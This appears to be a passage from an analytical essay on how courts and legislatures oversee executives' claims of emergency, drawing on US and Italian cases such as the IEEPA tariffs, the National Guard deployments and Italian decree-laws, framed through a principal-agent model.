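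The overseer's promise to leave the agent alone below the cap is harder to keep, because she can infer from his choice exactly how much he has overreacted. A fast emergency may help her here, because if a fire will be over before she can intervene, the agent can rely on his decision being final. In a slow emergency, such as a drought, she has months to change it.

A quota is easiest to keep when the agent can see all the cases together. With ten cases and a bias of 0.5, the four the agent names have an average urgency of 0.77, and the other six average 0.32. The overseer wants to uphold the four and refuse the rest, so she doesn't need to commit to the quota in advance.

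When cases arrive one at a time, the overseer is tempted to be too lenient with agents she trusts and too strict with those she doesn't. If an agent's bias is 0.2 and he has used up his quota, the average urgency behind another claim is still 0.7, so she would want to uphold it. He can foresee this and has little reason to save his claims. If his bias is 0.5, she can easily refuse a claim beyond the quota, but she will also want to refuse a claim he has saved for the last case, even though the quota allows it.

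An escape clause depends on the overseer's willingness to verify an agent's claims when time is short. If she waives the check whenever an agent says there is no time for it, he will say so whenever he wants more than the threshold. She could let him act first and verify afterwards, but she would then have to penalise him if the action was unjustified. An agent who can decide for himself that there is no time to verify has no effective limit, so a rule for emergencies should state who makes that decision.

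## Emergency powers under courts and legislatures

Constitutions and statutes differ in who may declare an emergency and who can overrule the declaration. In each arrangement below, the executive can act before anyone else agrees.

| Arrangement | Who claims urgency | Who can reverse | When | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | President | Congress, sometimes courts | any time afterwards | it continues if the President renews it each year |
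| US federal rule without public comment | agency | courts, if somebody sues | weeks to years later | the rule stands |
| US National Guard call-up | President | courts, if somebody sues | days to months later | the call-up stands |
| Italian decree-law | government | parliament | within 60 days | the decree lapses |

The last column matters because legislatures and courts examine only some of what executives do. In the running example, suppose the overseer investigates half of the agent's actions and learns the truth about them. If the unexamined actions stand, she gets the full 0.08 per case from real emergencies but suffers half the harm of the exaggerations. If they lapse, she avoids that harm but gets only 0.04 per case.

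With a bias of 0.2, letting them stand gives her 0.07 per case and letting them lapse gives her 0.04. With a bias of 0.5, the figures are about 0.018 and 0.04. Whatever share she examines, the two defaults are equally good at a bias of 0.4, the point at which she would stop upholding unchecked claims. So the best default is the decision she would make without looking. (This leaves out the harm that a decree does before it lapses.)

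### Declarations that last until someone ends them

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a President who declares an emergency gains access to special powers in other statutes. In *Manufactured Emergencies*, Tsai (2020) cites one count of more than 136 such statutes and another of 31 emergencies in force in February 2019.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes have no legal force unless the President has a chance to veto them, and Congress later amended the Act to comply. The President, as the informed agent, can now veto the reversal of his own claim, and Congress, as the overseer, needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House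 failed to override him.

When Tsai wrote, Congress had never ended an emergency under the Act. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

Many emergencies therefore last a long time. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts noted that dozens were still in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) alone. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago. He quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion.

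The length of the list is weak evidence of exaggeration. Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for economic sanctions, and if Congress is content with a sanctions programme, the President isn't getting anything Congress would refuse. The list does show that annual renewal is a poor safeguard when the person who made the claim also renews it.

### Decrees that lapse unless parliament acts

Article 77 of the Italian constitution allows the government to issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. The decree retroactively loses its effect unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days. This is the opposite of the American default, under which legislative silence counts as approval.

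By the early 1990s, governments were getting around the deadline by reissuing lapsed decrees, sometimes many times over, so that a measure parliament had never approved could stay in force for years. In judgment 360 of 1996, the Constitutional Court ruled that a government may not reissue an unconverted decree without new grounds of urgency.

A government can also make conversion of a decree a question of confidence. Members of its majority who think the decree is unnecessary can then stop it only by bringing down their own government. By the time they vote, people may also have spent money or signed contracts relying on the decree. Both make it harder for the overseer to reverse the decree, and as earlier examples showed, that gives an agent more freedom to exaggerate.

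In judgment 29 of 1995, the Constitutional Court said that it could strike down a decree if the lack of urgency was evident, even after Parliament had converted it into law. It first annulled a provision on this ground in judgment 171 of 2007. The provision, part of a decree on local authorities' finances, changed which convictions barred a person from local office, and the judges found no explanation of why that change was urgent. In judgment 128 of 2008, they annulled the expropriation of the Petruzzelli theatre in Bari, which the government had included in a decree on taxation and public finance.

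In both cases the judges could see what was wrong by comparing the provision with the rest of the decree, without knowing anything that only the government knew. A test of evident lack works well against an agent who attaches unrelated business to an urgent measure, but much less well against one who gives a plausible reason for haste.

### Rules without public comment

American agencies claim urgency in a more routine way. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version. The agency can skip this step if it has "good cause" to find that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

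The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in a 2012 report that agencies had published about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them, and had cited good cause for 77 per cent of those. For less important rules, the figures were 44 and 61 per cent. Not all of the good-cause claims were claims of urgency, since an agency can also call public comment unnecessary because a change is trivial.

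Agencies often invited comments on a major rule after issuing it, which resembles the provisional approval described earlier. But in about a third of these cases, the auditors found no response to the comments. Once a rule is in force, an agency has little reason to reopen it, and usually the only way to make it do so is to go to court.

Such a lawsuit is a form of fire-alarm oversight, so its results depend on who has the money and the motive to sue. A company harmed by a rule may well sue, but people who would have suggested a better rule usually cannot if the existing one doesn't injure them.

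### Fifty-one pandemic cases

LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* collects 51 lower federal court decisions on agencies' responses to COVID-19. She presents them as a study of the pandemic's first two years, although they date from September 2020 to July 2021. Judges ruled against the agency in 32 of them, or 62.7 per cent.

| Question before the judge | Decisions | Against the agency |
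|---|---|---|
| Did the agency have good cause to skip public comment? | 9 | 8 |
| Was its decision arbitrary or badly explained? | 21 | 12 |
| Did it stay within a reasonable reading of its statute? | 16 | 9 |
| All decisions, including some on other questions | 51 | 32 |

LeClercq counts a measure as invalidated even if a judge blocked it only temporarily, so some of the 32 agencies may have won later. Her third category also depends on the *Chevron* doctrine of deference, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

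The good-cause decisions come closest to testing urgency itself. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Homeland Security* (2020), the government had tightened the rules for skilled foreign workers without asking for public comment, citing pandemic unemployment. It issued the rules in October 2020, about half a year after the job losses began. The judge thought the agency had had enough time to take comment. He could measure the delay from the calendar, without knowing more about the labour market than the government did.

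LeClercq contrasts her figure with Cass Sunstein's finding that appeals courts upheld the executive in 85 per cent of cases about the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. She concludes that judges reviewed emergency measures far more vigorously during the pandemic. She may be right, but the studies differ in level of court, administration and kind of emergency. Most of her cases concern the first Trump administration, but she argues that judges were not reacting mainly to the President.

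### Why litigated cases are not a fair sample

Nobody sues over most emergency measures, and people who do sue choose measures they think they can defeat. The 62.7 per cent figure therefore does not show what share of emergency measures were unjustified.

Suppose agencies issue 1,000 emergency measures, of which 100 are unjustified. Opponents know roughly which ones are unjustified, and they sue over 30 of those and 20 of the justified ones. Judges who never make a mistake will rule against the agencies in 60 per cent of cases, although only 10 per cent of all measures are unjustified. If 300 measures were unjustified and opponents brought the same 50 cases, agencies would still lose 60 per cent of them.

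The rate is also a poor guide to how strict judges are. If judges become more deferential, opponents may stop bringing weak cases, and the remaining cases may succeed as often as before. If judges become stricter, agencies may drop their weakest measures before anyone sues. Prisoners and others with much at stake may go to court even when they will probably lose, which could partly explain why the government won so often after 2001, when many challengers were in detention.

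Governments also affect which cases judges decide, by withdrawing a measure or abandoning an appeal before a ruling. To learn how often agencies exaggerate, a researcher would have to take a random sample of emergency measures, including unchallenged ones, and compare each with what the agency knew at the time. LeClercq's study does show that judges in a serious emergency were willing to examine agencies' reasons and reject them.

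### Tariffs under emergency economic powers

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He declared two emergencies, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and the other over trade deficits. Tariffs on most Chinese goods rose to a combined 145 per cent within weeks.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets a President "regulate" importation during an emergency, and six of the nine justices concluded that this power does not include a power to tax.

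The justices ruled only on the scope of the emergency power, not on whether the emergencies were real or the President had exaggerated them. The government had argued that no court could review the declarations, but the justices did not need to settle that question because the tariffs would have been illegal however severe the emergency.

Judging scope suits an overseer who knows less than the agent, because judges can read a statute as well as a President can, and his private information about the danger gives him no advantage. Ruling on scope works like removing an option in advance, except that here the judges announced the limit almost a year after the main tariffs began. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion from them, according to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a page on the website of the Leadership Now Project, an advocacy group.

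The weakness of a ruling on scope is that an agent can make the same claim under another statute. The Leadership Now Project reports that the President imposed replacement tariffs within hours, under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The ruling therefore moved him from a power with no ceiling on tariffs to one that limits them to 15 per cent and 150 days.

### Troops in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

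The courts came closer to judging facts when the President sent soldiers into American cities. A statute lets him take control of a state's National Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of one, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. In June 2025, after protests against immigration arrests in Los Angeles, he called up 4,000 members of the California Guard for 60 days, against the governor's wishes.

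A district judge blocked the call-up within days. On 19 June a panel of the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed it to continue while the case went on. The judges rejected the government's claim that they had no power to review the decision, but they set an undemanding test. As the court restated it in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), the President's decision need only reflect "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment". (A colorable assessment is one that is at least plausible.)

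In October 2025 another panel used the same test to let a deployment in Portland, Oregon, go ahead. The panel relied partly on data the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

The President fared worse in Chicago, where he had called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard. WTTW News' *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump's National Guard Deployment* reports that District Judge April Perry examined the facts and found "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion. The regional appeals court also thought the evidence insufficient, even under the deference the Ninth Circuit had given the President. It left the troops under federal control but kept them off the streets, so the government could still have deployed them fairly quickly if the courts had later allowed it.

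The Supreme Court then decided the Chicago dispute on different grounds. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), it concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. On that reading, the President could call up the National Guard only if the army was legally allowed to enforce the law in that situation and he could not enforce it even with the army's help. The government had not shown that the army was legally allowed to do so in Chicago. The justices expressly left open whether courts can review a President's findings, so this too was a ruling on scope.

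The following month the President withdrew the troops from all three states. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government still held part of the California Guard six months after the original 60-day order.

On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit panel that had allowed the Los Angeles deployment ruled, two to one, that the deployment had been illegal. The Los Angeles Times reports that the majority rejected the claim of rebellion under the same lenient test. They defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole, and found that the government had no evidence of anything close to that. On the separate claim that the President could not enforce the law, they followed the Supreme Court's ruling on scope.

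The administration had tried to drop its appeal, and the third judge thought the panel should have let it do so without ruling, as Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* explains. If he had prevailed, the June 2025 decision would have remained the panel's last ruling on the facts, and a study of decided cases would have counted it as a win for the President.

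| Ruling | What the judges assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Ninth Circuit, June 2025 | facts, with great deference | deployment continues |
| Portland, Ninth Circuit, October 2025 | facts, with great deference | deployment may go ahead |
| Chicago, district court, October 2025 | facts | deployment blocked |
| Chicago, Supreme Court, December 2025 | scope of the power | deployment stays blocked |
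| Tariffs, Supreme Court, February 2026 | scope of the power | tariffs illegal |
| Los Angeles, Ninth Circuit, October 2026 | facts on rebellion, scope on the rest | deployment illegal |

The line between facts and scope is less clear than the table suggests, because the meaning of a word like "rebellion" or "unable" sets the overseer's cutoff. The Chicago district judge read "unable" to mean literally incapable. Justice Alito objected in his dissent that a President would then have to move every federal officer in the country to Illinois before he could call up the Guard. He preferred the everyday sense, in which a lawyer is "unable" to attend a trial because she has a more important hearing that day. Almost no evidence could satisfy the first reading, while a few violent protests might satisfy the second. A judge can therefore decide much of a case by choosing a definition, before she considers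 any facts about the protests.

### The case for deference

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the best-known defenders of judicial deference in emergencies. As LeClercq summarises their argument, the executive has better information than judges, and the gap widens in a crisis. Judges who insist on finding out more will delay the response, and people may die as a result. In national security cases, they may also force the government to reveal secrets that its policy depends on. Sensible judges know this, so they uphold the executive's actions, using vague legal terms such as "reasonable" to avoid openly suspending the law.

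Posner and Vermeule's argument is partly a prediction that legislators and judges will have "no real choice but to hand the reins to the executive". The record after 2001 fits that prediction fairly well, but the pandemic cases and the rulings of 2025 and 2026 do not.

In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries early in the pandemic and found that courts, legislatures and local governments had all played important roles in constraining national executives. They argue that the theory of the unconstrained executive comes from national security crises, where the executive holds most of the information and has to move fast. A pandemic develops slowly, the information is spread among many people, and local governments have to carry out much of the response. On this view, how much judges should defer to the executive depends on the kind of emergency.

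The argument from ignorance is also incomplete, because a judge's inability to check a claim is not in itself a reason to uphold it. In the running example, the uninformed overseer upholds claims only when the agent's bias is small enough. Someone who wants judges to defer must therefore also believe that executives roughly share the law's aims, or that wrongly reversing them does much more harm than wrongly upholding them.

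Wrongful reversal could be disastrous. In his separate opinion in the Chicago case, Justice Kavanaugh imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with local police outnumbered and the army too far away. He wrote that, under the Court's reading of the statute, the President presumably could not call up the Guard in that situation. A ruling that limits a statute's scope blocks the use of the power in real emergencies as well as exaggerated ones, which is a good reason for judges to look at the facts too.

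### The case for scrutiny

Tsai argues that deference rewards Presidents who lie. If judges accept any claim of emergency, a President whose weak claim is challenged does better to exaggerate further than to back down. He proposes that judges stop deferring whenever they have reason to believe that officials are lying or have grossly exaggerated a problem. He also wants judges to review, at least minimally, the facts on which the emergency depends. They would still defer to officials who make an honest mistake.

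The two proposals depend on each other. A judge who never reviews the facts will seldom have reason to suspect a lie, so without that review the threat to withdraw deference would rarely matter. Presidents and their lawyers appear before the same courts for years, so they usually have a reputation to protect.

Tsai draws support from *Ex parte Milligan*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a military commission try a civilian and insisted that the necessity for martial law be "actual and present". But the Court decided that case in 1866, after the Civil War had ended, when a mistake would have done little harm. In 1944, during World War II, the Court accepted the army's claim in *Korematsu v. United States* that it had to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Forty years later a federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence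 that undermined the army's claim.

Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, calls the October decision important for judicial review of emergency powers. He has long argued that courts should review the use of these powers without special deference. If a President's word is enough to establish that an invasion or emergency exists, a law that reserves a power for invasions or emergencies does not limit him.

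### What the recent record says about each side

Judges ruled provisionally on the Los Angeles call-up within days, which was fast enough to matter, but the Ninth Circuit took 16 months to correct a provisional ruling. An overseer in this position has to choose a default for the meantime, and the Ninth Circuit chose to let the troops stay.

The information gap was also smaller than the case for deference assumes. The protests took place in public, and states had their own police reports to show the judges. Posner and Vermeule's argument is much more convincing when the threat is secret. It is weakest when the public facts look calm and the executive's claim is surprising. In the model of review described earlier, the overseer also stops upholding everything under those conditions.

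The executive's superior information helps a court only if the executive reports it accurately. In the Portland case, the judges who deferred to the executive relied on false data, so they upheld a deployment on grounds that did not exist. They could have discovered this only by checking the figures, which a deferential test discourages. Under Tsai's approach, judges would also trust the department's figures less in the next case.

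The record contains less evidence about wrongful reversals. Federal officers went on making immigration arrests in Chicago without the Guard, so they could still enforce the law to some extent. That does not show how much danger they faced or how much safer soldiers would have made them. It is also unclear whether the President would have called up more or fewer troops if he had expected no review. He might have called up fewer because of the bailout effect, in which an executive who expects judges to stop his mistakes may act more boldly.

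The President sometimes lost even when courts deferred to him on the facts. The Ninth Circuit used the same test in all three of its decisions, and the Chicago appeals court found the evidence too weak even with deference. The lenient test still required some evidence, and the results varied with how much the government produced and how closely judges read it.

### Why a cautious court may let authority grow

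A court may uphold a claim it considers exaggerated because it worries about the next emergency. William Howell, Kenneth Shepsle and Stephane Wolton model this problem in *Executive Absolutism*. In each period an executive claims more authority, and a court upholds or rejects the claim. After a rejection, the executive can never acquire more authority. The court wants to limit the executive's power, but it also wants him to be able to respond to future crises.

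Suppose the executive claims one new power every year. In nine years out of ten, the power does slightly more harm than good, and the court values it at −1. In the other year, a grave crisis makes the new power worth 20. The court does not know in advance which year that will be.

| What the court does over ten years | Average value to the court | New powers the executive gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the first weak claim, which ends all growth | 0 | 0 |
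| Upholds every claim | 11 | 10 |
| Rejects weak claims only, if it could do so without blocking later ones | 20 | 1 |

The third policy is the best, but it is not possible in the model. The court therefore upholds a claim it would reject on its merits, because rejecting it would leave the executive without the power he needs in the grave crisis. The court faces the same choice the next year. Each decision is reasonable, but at the end the executive holds nine powers the court would rather he did not have. Howell and colleagues find that competitive elections do not fundamentally change the result.

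The executive in this example does not have to deceive anyone, because the court upholds its claims knowing that nine in ten are weak. The court would therefore benefit from a way to reject one claim without rejecting the next, but not from better evidence about the current case.

Real courts can rule against a President without ruling out the same power in a later crisis, which is the main reason to doubt that authority must always grow as it does in the model. Like the court in the model, Justice Kavanaugh worried about "future crises that we cannot now foresee", but he still voted against the President in the Chicago case. He reasoned only that the President had not yet determined that the army was unable to do the job, so a President who made that determination in a later crisis could try again.

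The tariff ruling was much broader, since no President can now impose tariffs under IEEPA, whatever the emergency. But the executive can still impose limited tariffs under other statutes. A court can reject a claim more easily when the legislature has already given the executive a narrower power to use instead. Where no such power exists, judges have to weigh the current exaggeration against a future emergency that may never come. The model explains well why they might let the claim stand.
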